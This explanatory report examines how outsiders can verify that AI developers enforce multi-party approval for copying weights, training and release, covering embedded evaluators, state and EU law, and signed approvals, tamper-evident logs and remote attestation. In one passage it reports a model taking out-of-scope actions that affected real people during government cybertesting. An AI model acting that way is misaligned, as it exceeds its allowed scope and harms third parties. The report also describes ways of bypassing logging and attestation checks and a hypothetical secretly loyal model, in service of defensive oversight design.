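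Six METR employees now have workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication of their conclusions. This clearly improves on the terms of the October review, because a company can no longer suppress an unwelcome conclusion by itself.

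Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) describes evaluators who can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to employees. To examine an approval rule, these evaluators could ask an engineer to show how people get access to the weights in practice, or spend a morning with an approver to see how long each decision takes. They could also notice changes to the rule that an annual visitor would probably miss.

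Whether evaluators will do any of this depends on their instructions, and Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic is also paying for the work, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that the company itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Each partner expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, so Accenture would have a large business to protect if it had to publish something damaging.

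Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants' independence rules would probably disqualify METR from such work.

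The objection about social ties is serious, but METR has called its host's evidence far from adequate. A captive reviewer would be unlikely to do that, so METR's record counts against the strongest version of the objection. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement when it matters most, whereas a bank cannot turn away its supervisors when they ask for the chief executive's emails. Ending the arrangement suddenly would at least warn the public, provided that the evaluators were free to explain why they had left.

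### What the law lets a government demand

Governments test some models with the developers' consent. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 and published a report on the model's worrying behaviour in August 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. But a government needs access to the company's records and staff to learn who approved a model's release or who can copy its weights, because testing the model does not reveal either.

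California's SB 53 is in force, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, and the European Union's AI Act also covers advanced models. None of these laws requires several people to approve the copying of weights, a training run or a release. The AI Act does contain a two-person rule, but it applies to AI that identifies people at a distance from biometric data such as their faces. Under Article 14, users of these systems generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

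SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so the state can enforce a two-party rule if a framework includes one. The framework must also describe the company's internal governance and how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models. A developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. New York's law also requires developers to publish a framework. In Illinois, the framework must cover cybersecurity and internal governance, and developers must update it every year, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

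However, the developer chooses what to promise. Anthropic has a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that this framework "contains no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. A verifier should check which document contains a company's two-party rule before assuming that the law supports the rule.

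In Europe, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories send their framework and a report on each covered model to the European Commission's AI Office, and publish only summaries, where needed. They must also specify which attackers their security aims to stop, and these must include insiders. The code recommends multi-factor authentication for access to weights, which makes one person prove their identity in two ways but, unlike multi-party approval, doesn't involve a second person.

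**Reporting incidents.** Under California's SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's limit will be 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). But under SB 53, unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a company discovered that an executive had secretly copied the weights, and no one had been hurt as a result, it would not have to report the copying as unauthorised access or theft.

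The European code is stricter on this point. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including theft of its weights, within five days, even if nobody was hurt. The five days start when the company becomes aware of the breach, so the rule helps little if only the person who copied the weights knows about it.

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The law also sets rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results. An auditor would have good reason to test two-party control if the developer's framework includes it, but if the framework mentions only "strict access controls", the auditor could probably approve the company's compliance without trying to copy a file.

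SB 53 has no such requirement, although developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risks. Under the European code, outside evaluators must in many cases test the model, but not the company's approvals. California has begun to regulate AI auditors. According to Transparency Coalition, one new law there starts work on standards, and another creates a state registry and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system.

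The European Commission has the widest powers to inspect AI companies. It can demand any information it needs to judge whether a provider complies with the AI Act, and fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models, so the Commission could probably ask who can copy the weights and with whose approval. The Act may not apply at all to a model that a company keeps strictly for internal use.

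American states can do less. California's attorney general can investigate a suspected breach and sue, but the state's SB 53 gives no official a routine right to inspect servers or question approvers. New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and report on them each year, but it does not station inspectors at the companies.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, use the title phrase to describe the thinking behind SB 53. The law relies on developers to design their own practices and disclose the evidence for them, and on public bodies to check their claims. The researchers conclude that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. For approval rules, the state has so far developed the trust part of this approach much more than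 the verification part.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for each company to have four layers: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers.

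The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates that the six companies had accepted, with SpaceX now answering for xAI. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

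Supporters regard the accord as proof that the industry can govern itself. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that safety is how companies earn trust and does not conflict with innovation. Another advantage of the accord is its early first deadline. If the companies meet it, all six will have an outside auditor at least a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins, and the auditors can start learning how the companies work.

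Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start". Stan notes that the accord sets no date by which auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and then wait years for a result. The accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, which Desai had objected to. A signatory could choose a firm that knows accounting controls well but knows very little about AI clusters, or the reverse.

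For approval rules, the accord's scope may matter more than its lack of legal force. The controls it describes are meant to monitor what models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems. An auditor could assess all of them without checking whether the chief executive, acting alone, can copy the weights. Amazon and Microsoft, whose data centres hold copies of Claude, are not among the six signatories. A company that wanted the audit to cover its approval rule could add the rule to its minimum standards in January.

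### What a board committee could add

Under the accord, the board committee receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both the internal and external auditors. This could solve a problem OpenAI's directors had in 2022, when much of what they knew about safety approvals came from Sam Altman. The committee can learn of a bypass directly from an auditor, without waiting for the chief executive to mention it. It can also order tests that an auditor would struggle to get management to accept, such as trying to use the emergency override without warning the executives.

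A board committee's value depends on who can remove its members. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta and could replace any troublesome director, even a formally independent one. The committee also needs its own budget for experts, because directors who meet a few times a year cannot judge a storage system's settings themselves.

OpenAI already has a committee with more formal power than the accord requires. When the company restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced conditions that let its nonprofit parent's safety and security committee require precautions, up to halting a model's release. The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board. The committee's power is a veto, so a release can go ahead if the committee does nothing, whereas an approval rule would block the release until the committee agreed. A veto is also harder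 to verify, because the committee stays silent both when it has examined a model and is satisfied and when it has never heard about the model.

### Evaluators sent by the government

The accord's signatories accepted that turning their commitments into law may eventually make sense. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies. Even if Congress passed the bill, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026).

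There is a precedent in nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed resident inspectors at reactor sites. Its rules give them immediate access equivalent to that of regular employees. This is close to what Anthropic now offers METR, except that a reactor operator has no right to withdraw the access. The rules also forbid plant staff from announcing an inspector's arrival to others on site unless the inspector asks them to.

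Similar powers would let a government evaluator see how an approval rule works on an ordinary day, without giving administrators time to restore a setting they had switched off. But the government would have to compete with AI companies' pay to hire qualified evaluators. The evaluators would also know some of the industry's most valuable secrets, so foreign intelligence services could try to recruit them. The government could reduce that risk by giving evaluators no standing access to the weights and requiring a second evaluator to approve any exception.

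## Signed approvals and tamper-evident logs

An evaluator working inside an AI company can watch an approval happen, but a director or regulator who asks about it a year later has only the records, which the company usually wrote. Digital signatures make those records much harder to fake, because an outsider can check a signed approval without trusting the system that stored it.

### Signing a request

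Suppose an engineer wants to copy a finished model to a new data centre. The request contains the action, the model's hash, the destination, the purpose, an expiry time and a serial number that no earlier request has used. Each approver signs the request with a secret key, preferably stored on a small device they carry. Every secret key has a matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them, and the storage server has a list of the approvers' public keys. Before copying the file, the server computes its hash, compares it with the hash in the request, checks the time and the serial number, and counts the valid signatures. The server refuses the request if fewer than k different approvers have signed it.

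Most of these details block a specific bypass. The hash stops someone from using approval for a small, harmless model to copy the company's best one. The expiry time stops them from saving an approval for months, and the serial number stops them from using it twice. The server cannot judge whether the stated purpose is true, but an auditor can look into it later. If anyone changes a word of the request after the approvers sign it, the signatures no longer match.

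The approvers still have to know what they are signing, which Bybit's signers did not. A hash is little help, since it usually appears as a string of 64 characters. The approver's device should therefore display the request itself, with the model's name taken from a list that the engineer cannot edit. Approving a training run is harder because the finished weights do not exist yet. The approvers can instead sign the hashes of the training code, settings and data, and a limit on how much computing the run may use.

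### Splitting a key

A company can also encrypt the weights and split the decryption key into n shares, any k of which can rebuild it. For k = 2, the method uses a straight line. Let the key be 7, and choose a random line that equals 7 at x = 0, such as f(x) = 7 + 3x. The three shares are the line's values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. The first share alone doesn't reveal the key, because a line through one point can have any value at x = 0. Anyone who also has the third share can work out that the line rises by 3 at each step, so the key is 7. For larger k, the line becomes a curve that takes k points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and a special arithmetic in which fewer than k shares reveal nothing about the key.

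Once k people combine their shares, the machine that combined them holds the whole key. Its administrator could save a copy and decrypt the weights from then on without asking anyone, so the k-of-n rule might restrict only the first use. With signed approvals, the server needs a new set for every request. But the server can already read the weights, so an administrator who controls it may be able to skip the check. A company can use both methods, splitting the key to protect backups it rarely opens and requiring signatures for everyday access.

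With threshold cryptography, the whole key never has to exist in one place. Each shareholder's device does part of the calculation with its own share, and the partial results combine into a signature or a decrypted file. A typical threshold signature looks the same as one made with a single ordinary key, so an outsider cannot tell from it who took part, or even that more than one person did. Separate signatures take up more space but show which keys the approvers used. Threshold decryption still leaves the decrypted weights in the memory of whatever machine runs the model, where someone with enough control over that machine can copy them.

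### Keys and people

A valid set of signatures proves that someone used k of the listed keys, but not that k people freely chose to approve. One person may control several keys, as Multichain's chief executive apparently did. An administrator who set up the approvers' devices may have kept copies of their keys, or an approver may have lent a device to an assistant. Two approvers may have signed because their chief executive was standing beside them.

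Cryptographers can narrow some of these gaps. A verifier can check that an approver can currently use a key by sending them a random number to sign. Some devices can produce a manufacturer's certificate that the key was generated inside the device and cannot leave it, which makes hidden copies much less likely. Researchers have also designed proofs that a person knows the key itself, rather than just having a way to get it used. But none of these methods can show that the approver won't hand over the device or sign whatever their boss sends.

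A verifier can learn more by meeting the approvers. The verifier could watch each approver create a key, record the public half, and return each year to ask for a fresh signature. If a new key appears on the server's list between visits, the verifier can ask whose it is.

A company could also give some of the keys to outsiders, whose pay does not depend on the chief executive. But if any three of five keys are enough, one side can always act without the other. Employees can do so if they hold three keys, and outsiders can if employees hold only two. To prevent this with a single threshold of k keys, each side must hold fewer than k, so there can be at most 2k − 2 keys in total, or four when k is three. It is simpler to set separate quotas, such as requiring approval from two of the company's own approvers and one of three outsiders.

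### The key ceremonies for the internet's root

The internet has relied on outside key-holders since 2010. Its domain name system translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let computers check that the answers are genuine. These signatures form a chain starting with one key, the root key signing key (KSK). An affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names, manages the key as part of a set of functions known as IANA.

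IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to take part whenever the key is used. The officers must come from organisations with no ties to the operator or to Verisign, which maintains the root's records. The two sites, in California and Virginia, each have their own seven officers. IANA's public list, *Trusted Community Representatives*, names the 14 current officers, who come from 13 countries. Seven more outsiders hold shares of a key that protects the backups. Rebuilding that key takes five shares, and the policy forbids any person or organisation from holding all of it.

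IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* explains that each officer keeps a metal key to a safe deposit box at the site. The box contains a smart card, and three cards activate a sealed device that stores the root key. The officers do not carry any part of the root key themselves. All the cards have the same PIN, 11223344, which the operator publishes in its policy, so security depends on the boxes, the building and the witnesses, not on the PIN.

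APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an account by one of the officers, describes how ICANN's staff then carry out the signing from a written script, while the officers check seals and serial numbers and watch for departures from the script. The device never connects to a network, and it can destroy the key if it detects tampering. The arrangement in effect has separate quotas, because using the key requires both the staff and three officers.

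The operator publishes the evidence afterwards. For the ceremony of 12 August 2026, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the planned script, the script with notes made on the day, footage from three cameras, the logs of the signing computer and the sealed device, and a copy of the computer's operating system with its hash. A member of the public could use these to check every step. Independent auditors also report publicly on the controls, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Information*.

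In February 2020, a safe jammed the day before a ceremony. A locksmith spent 20 hours drilling it open while staff took turns guarding the room. The ceremony was delayed for the first time in ten years, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* (2020).

Two months later, the pandemic stopped the officers from travelling. If each officer had an independent 20% chance of being unavailable, fewer than three of the seven would be available only about 0.5% of the time, but a pandemic keeps everyone at home at once. Officers posted their metal keys to California in tamper-evident bags, and different ICANN staff members took charge of them. ICANN announced that only seven people would be in the room, with the officers taking part over the internet. They would also produce nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so nobody had to meet again that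 year.

For that ceremony, the operator's employees physically held everything they needed to use the root key. The outsiders could watch and object, but they could not have stopped the signing by withholding their keys. ICANN's board had approved the plan, and the operator had amended its written policy about two weeks earlier to allow for extra signatures. A committee approves such changes, and the policy does not require the officers' consent. Outsiders can assess all of this because it was public.

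The operator also has a permanent emergency override. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes on camera if the officers are unavailable and the signatures are about to expire. If both sites are out of reach, staff may create a temporary root key elsewhere. Because the operator can bypass the three-of-seven rule, the rule does not bind by the strict definition used here. It is still useful to a verifier, because the operator would struggle to hide a drilled box from the officer whose key no longer fits.

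The officers' independence is also limited. The operator chooses them and may dismiss one who misses a year of ceremonies, according to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*. They are volunteers, though they can get help with travel costs, and they undergo background checks. The APNIC article treats geography as a greater concern, because both sites are in the United States and the government could prevent foreign officers from reaching them.

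An AI developer could use the same kind of ceremony for rare decisions, such as releasing a major new model, but it would be too slow for everyday access to weights. A ceremony takes about four hours, so copying the weights 10,000 times a year would take 40,000 hours. Everyday access needs software that checks approvals in seconds and a record that outsiders can trust without watching the film.

### How a tamper-evident log works

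A company could store its signed approvals in an ordinary database, but then an administrator could delete an embarrassing one. A tamper-evident log makes such a deletion detectable by combining the hashes of all the entries into a tree. Here is a tree for a log with eight entries:

```
                    root
               /            \
          H1-4                H5-8
         /    \              /    \
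      H1-2    H3-4        H5-6    H7-8
      /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
     h1  h2  h3  h4      h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The bottom row contains the hash of each entry. The log joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. Changing one letter in any entry changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root. The operator signs the root and gives it to outsiders. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives the exact rules, including what to do when the number of entries is not a power of two.

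A regulator who has the root and a copy of an entry can check whether the log contains that entry without seeing any others. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends the hashes h4, H1-2 and H5-8. The regulator hashes entry 3 to get h3, joins h3 with h4 to get H3-4, joins H1-2 with H3-4 to get H1-4, and joins H1-4 with H5-8. If the result equals the root, the entry is in the log, because the operator would have to break the hash function to find hashes that gave the same result for an entry that wasn't.

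This inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so doubling the log adds only one hash. For a log with 2^20 entries, or about a million, the proof needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

**Proving that the log has only grown.** Suppose the regulator saved the root when the log had four entries, which was H1-4. The log now has eight entries and a new root. The operator sends H5-8, and the regulator hashes the saved H1-4 together with it. If the result equals the new root, the first four entries have not changed. If someone had altered entry 2, the result would not match. This consistency proof takes a few more hashes when the old log ends partway through a branch, but never more than 21 for a million entries.

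**Comparing copies.** Both proofs compare the log with a root that the operator supplied, and a dishonest operator can keep two logs. The board might receive the root of a log that records the chief executive's midnight copy of the weights, while the regulator receives the root of one that omits it. Each log would pass every test. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can defeat the checks by showing different people different versions, but their specification leaves out the remedy, which is for the people who receive roots to compare them. If the board and the regulator have different roots for the same number of entries, those roots, both signed by the operator, are evidence that it was dishonest.

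The comparison takes little effort and reveals almost nothing about the entries. A company could send a fresh root every hour to its board, its auditor and several regulators, or print one in a newspaper. Nobody can reconstruct the entries from a root, provided each entry includes random text so that outsiders can't guess its contents. When an auditor later asks for the complete log, the company has to hand over entries that reproduce the root it published, so it can't leave out awkward ones without the auditor noticing.

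But outsiders cannot use a log to detect events that nobody entered. If an administrator copies the weights through a route that does not write to the log, the tree stays consistent. Proposals to build logging into AI chips are partly meant to close this gap. Another approach is to have the server copy nothing until it receives proof that the approval is in the log. That works only on routes that pass through the server, and only if outsiders have proof of which code the server runs to check the signatures.

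### Certificate Transparency

The largest test of such logs comes from the web. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site sends a certificate, a signed statement that the site belongs to the bank. Hundreds of organisations called certificate authorities have been able to issue these, and a browser that trusts an authority will generally accept its certificate for any site. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. Someone used some of them to intercept the Gmail traffic of people in Iran. DigiNotar went bankrupt that September, and engineers at Google began work on Certificate Transparency, a system of public certificate logs.

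Logging is compulsory in practice because browsers enforce it. Since 2018, Chrome has refused new certificates that lack evidence of logging, and desktop Firefox has done the same since February 2025. An authority can still issue a certificate in secret, but most people's browsers will reject it. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they did not order.

The logs have helped expose misconduct by certificate authorities. According to ivision, Andrew Ayer used his log-monitoring service to find improper test certificates from the authority Certinomis. Certinomis had many other problems and lost its trusted status in 2019. Three other authorities had lost theirs earlier, after problems were found through the logs. In 2016, Google began requiring Symantec to log every new certificate because the company had issued 187 without the domain owners' knowledge.

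A more recent case shows how long a logged event can go unnoticed. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued, without Cloudflare's permission, 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that belongs to the internet company. The certificates were in the public logs, but nobody raised the alarm until September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued. Cloudflare runs some of these logs and sells alerts based on them. It admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that its monitoring did not cover this kind of certificate, that it had too many alerts to read, and that it had not turned on alerts for all of its own domains. It also misjudged two private reports before its engineers noticed a public one, apparently Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025).

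Cloudflare calls the detection lucky. Most of the programs that would have relied on these certificates do not require them to be logged, so Fina could have left them out. Fina said that the certificates were internal tests and that it had destroyed the secret keys. Cloudflare replied that it could not verify this, although it found no evidence of misuse.

Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* makes a similar distinction. Publishing every certificate prevents secret ones, but only makes it possible "at least in principle" to notice a bad one. Someone still has to check the log and know what should be in it. For approvals at an AI company, the approvers are best placed to do this. If the log notified approvers whenever their keys were used, an approver would learn the same day that an administrator had used a copy of their key.

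The system browsers use also has a delay. A log normally answers a new certificate with a signed promise to include it, typically within 24 hours. That is quick enough for certificates, which last for months, but someone could copy a two-terabyte model in under half an hour. A server that guards weights should therefore wait for the inclusion proof rather than rely on the promise. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for the web, using a new type of certificate with public logging built in. The design is still a draft.

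Logs can also be shut down. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, would shut down its older logs in February 2026 in favour of a newer design. An auditor who may need to prove something about an approval years later should keep a copy of the log.

### Signed records in AI development

Certificate Transparency works because a certificate is useless unless browsers accept it. The root key is protected in a similar way, since a replacement is useless until computers around the world trust it. Model weights lack this protection because chips run an unapproved copy as well as an approved one, without checking for signatures. A log of approvals can therefore do more to prevent unapproved releases than unapproved copying. Cloud companies and large customers could refuse to run a model that lacked k logged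 approvals, just as browsers refuse unlogged certificates, but a thief who secretly copies the weights doesn't need anyone outside the company to accept them.

Some of the necessary tools are already in use. In April 2025, Google and its partners released the first stable version of a library for signing AI models, which can record the signatures in a public log. Anyone who downloads a signed model can check that it is the one its developer published. Google says the log makes it impossible to show different users different versions, but that holds only if someone independent compares the copies of the log that different users see. The library is meant to prove who made a model, not that several people agreed to release it. A developer could have the required number of approvers sign the same hash, but Anthropic, for one, has not said whether its two-party control produces signatures that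 an outsider could check.

**Records of training.** A signature on a finished model doesn't show how the developer trained it. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that records the training it performs. A user submits a dataset, a starting model and some settings, but cannot run their own code. The platform trains the model, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs the result. Anyone with the platform's public key can later check whether a file has changed.

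In the researchers' tests, producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. That is encouraging, but the tests used one small computer with a consumer graphics chip. Hashing two terabytes at a gigabyte a second would take more than half an hour, although a company could spread the work over many machines. The platform also supports only a few simple kinds of training, and the researchers describe it as a proof of concept, not ready for real use.

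The record is only as trustworthy as the platform's operator, which is the bigger obstacle for a verifier. Vandendriessche and colleagues treat the platform as a neutral third party and suggest that a government consumer agency could back it. But a leading AI developer trains on its own machines, so it would be writing the records about itself. One key signs every record, so whoever controls it can sign false records. The researchers also concede that a flaw in the platform might let someone train a model without leaving a record.

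An accurate record can fail to reveal a harmful dataset, because the platform checks that a dataset is in the right format, not what it teaches. If an executive slipped in examples that made a model secretly loyal to one person, the record would still list the correct hash for the dataset and the signature would be valid. An investigator who later suspected the model could at least use the hash to prove which data the company had used, provided the company had kept the data.

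**Reviewed code.** Training runs and approval systems depend on software, so a verifier also wants to know that nobody can change it alone. At xAI, someone bypassed the review process for changes to Grok's prompt. A stronger arrangement allows only reviewed code to run. Reviewers sign the hash of the new code, a separate machine builds the program from that code and signs it, and the servers run only programs with that machine's signature. If the build is reproducible, an outsider with access to the code can repeat it and check that the resulting program has the same hash as the signed one.

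Software companies already have tools for signing approvals and keeping tamper-evident logs. But a signature on a change shows who made it and doesn't show that a second person read it. Anthropic's additional reviews cover only some of the signed changes to its security code. The machine that signs programs also needs its own approval rule, because anyone who controls it can sign unreviewed code.

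**Safety tests that outsiders can replay.** In August 2026, Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposed a way to check a developer's safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release. Outsiders currently cannot confirm that the model the developer tested is the one it sells, or that the published transcripts are complete. A model may also change while keeping the same name.

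Tang proposes that developers publish a hash with the name of every version they deploy. They would record the safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip, so that nobody could leave out an unfavorable transcript. They would also deposit a copy of the model with a third party and commit in advance to a condition for making it public, such as freely available models surpassing it in every dangerous ability. After the release, anyone could check the hash, rerun the tests and compare the answers. Until then, a developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the model with a given hash produced a given answer without revealing the weights.

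This would complement signed approvals. If k approvers had signed the hash of the model they tested, and customers could see the hash of the model they were using, a swap between approval and release would be obvious. But much of the scheme is only a proposal, and parts of it are hard to carry out. Large models often give slightly different answers to the same question because chips can add numbers in different orders, so a developer has to run them in a special way to make a replay exact. Zero-knowledge proofs require far more computing than running the model.

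The deposited copy is also a new target, because whoever holds it can run the model. The third party therefore needs an approval rule at least as strong as the developer's, and someone has to check that rule too. The developer would also want a say in deciding when the condition for release had been met, but if it could postpone that decision indefinitely, it could prevent anyone from replaying the tests.

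## Remote attestation of the system that enforces the rule

The storage server in the last section refuses to copy a model without enough signatures, but an outsider who reads its published code cannot tell whether the server is running that code. Remote attestation is meant to let the outsider check, by having a chip in the server sign a report of the software the server has loaded. The report has to come from the chip because, as Bursell explains in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, someone who distrusts a machine's operator learns nothing from the operator's own assurance that the right program is running in a protected environment.

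### How remote attestation works

The maker puts a unique secret key into each chip at the factory and signs a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone who trusts the maker can recognise a genuine chip. The factory key usually certifies other keys that sign the reports, but the chain of certificates still leads back to the maker.

A machine loads its software in stages when it starts. Code built into the chip loads the firmware, which loads a small program called a bootloader, which loads the operating system, which finally loads the application. In a measured start-up, each stage hashes the next one before running it. The chip combines the hashes in a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite. If h is the hash of the next piece of software, the register changes like this:

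new value = H(old value, h)

Here H is the hash function, applied to the two values joined together. Changing any piece of software changes every later value. A malicious program that loads late in the sequence cannot restore the value an untampered start-up would have produced without breaking the hash function.

The application then runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected part of the chip. Many recent TEEs can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes one made by AMD. The chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the rest of the computer's software never has, so even an administrator with full control of that software cannot see what the protected program is doing.

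To check the machine, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip writes a report that lists this number, the hash of the loaded software and the chip's firmware version, and shows whether debugging tools that could expose the protected memory are enabled. It signs the report and returns it. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates, and confirms that the report contains the number it sent, so that the company can't reuse an old report. The verifier then builds the published code, hashes the result and compares that hash with the one in the report.

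An administrator could still pass the verifier's challenge to a machine running the correct software, return its report, and then continue the session from a machine running altered software. To prevent this, the attested program creates its own key pair and includes the public key in the report. The verifier encrypts everything it sends afterwards with that key, so only the attested program can read it.

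### Processors and AI chips

In a server for large AI models, ordinary processors (CPUs) run the operating system and the programs that check approvals. AI chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), hold the decrypted weights and do most of the calculations.

A verifier needs attestation reports from both the CPU and the GPU. A trustworthy program on the CPU could send the weights to a GPU with altered firmware or disabled memory protection. A genuine GPU accepts work from any program the CPU is running, including one that copies the weights to an outside address.

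A valid CPU report and a valid GPU report could come from different machines. To address this, *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the challenges to the CPU and the GPU from the same inputs, which ties both reports to a single connection. The framework is a draft from MITRE, a US nonprofit research organisation, written with two security companies. It requires a separate report from every GPU in a machine, and the whole machine fails attestation if any GPU does.

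Leading models need many GPUs working together, which was a serious obstacle to attestation until recently. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. Nvidia says the protection covers the full rack. A training run on 100,000 GPUs would need almost 1,400 such racks, and the connections between racks would need protection too.

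### A design for two approvals

Suppose a developer stores its weights only in encrypted form, and a key service holds the decryption key. The service releases the key only to a machine whose report contains the hash of a specific gate program. That program decrypts the weights only for a request with valid signatures from both the developer and an outside party, such as an auditor.

The key service also needs protection, because an administrator who could read its memory could take the key and ignore the gate program. It therefore runs in its own TEE and creates the key there, so no employee ever has a copy. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that a machine must not load weights before the relevant parties have accepted its report, or the weights will spend some time on a machine nobody has checked.

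Suppose an engineer makes a routine request to copy the model to a new cluster, and a colleague and the outside party both sign it. The gate program checks the signatures and requests reports on the CPUs and GPUs in the new cluster's machines. If the signatures and reports pass, it encrypts the weights so that only those machines can read them. This secures enforcement, because the copy cannot happen without the check. It also extends coverage to the new copy, as long as the software in the new cluster applies the same rule. The outside signature, unlike the attestation, also helps with independence.

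If the chief executive signs a request but the outside party refuses to, the gate program rejects it. An administrator can restart the machine, disconnect it or delete the program, but none of this produces a decrypted copy, so the rule binds the administrator too.

The administrator might instead try to add a friend to the list of outside signers. The chip must therefore measure that list along with the program, as well as the setting that requires two signatures. If that setting is not measured, an administrator can change it from two to one and the attestation report will look the same. Companies can easily overlook such settings. Gloria Z notes that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized gaps of this kind when it audited WhatsApp's private AI service.

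A software update that drops the rule would have a different hash. The company could install it, but the key service would not release the key to it. Adding a hash to the accepted list takes the same two approvals, which keeps changes under control as long as the outside party compares the new code with the old before signing. Updates to the key service itself need the same approvals and comparison.

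This makes the outside party responsible for ongoing work. Most updates fix faults, and a gate program with a known security hole may be more dangerous than a replacement that nobody has finished reviewing. The key service must also remove old hashes from its list. Otherwise, an attacker could reinstall an old approved version and exploit a hole that the company has since fixed.

An emergency override can be narrow, because nobody needs the key to stop a model. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design does not guarantee that a protected program keeps running, and that whoever controls the machine can shut it down at any time. The override only has to cover cases where the company must use or move the weights and cannot reach the outside party, such as a fire at a data centre. The gate program might then accept approval from three company officers after a six-hour wait, for one named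 destination.

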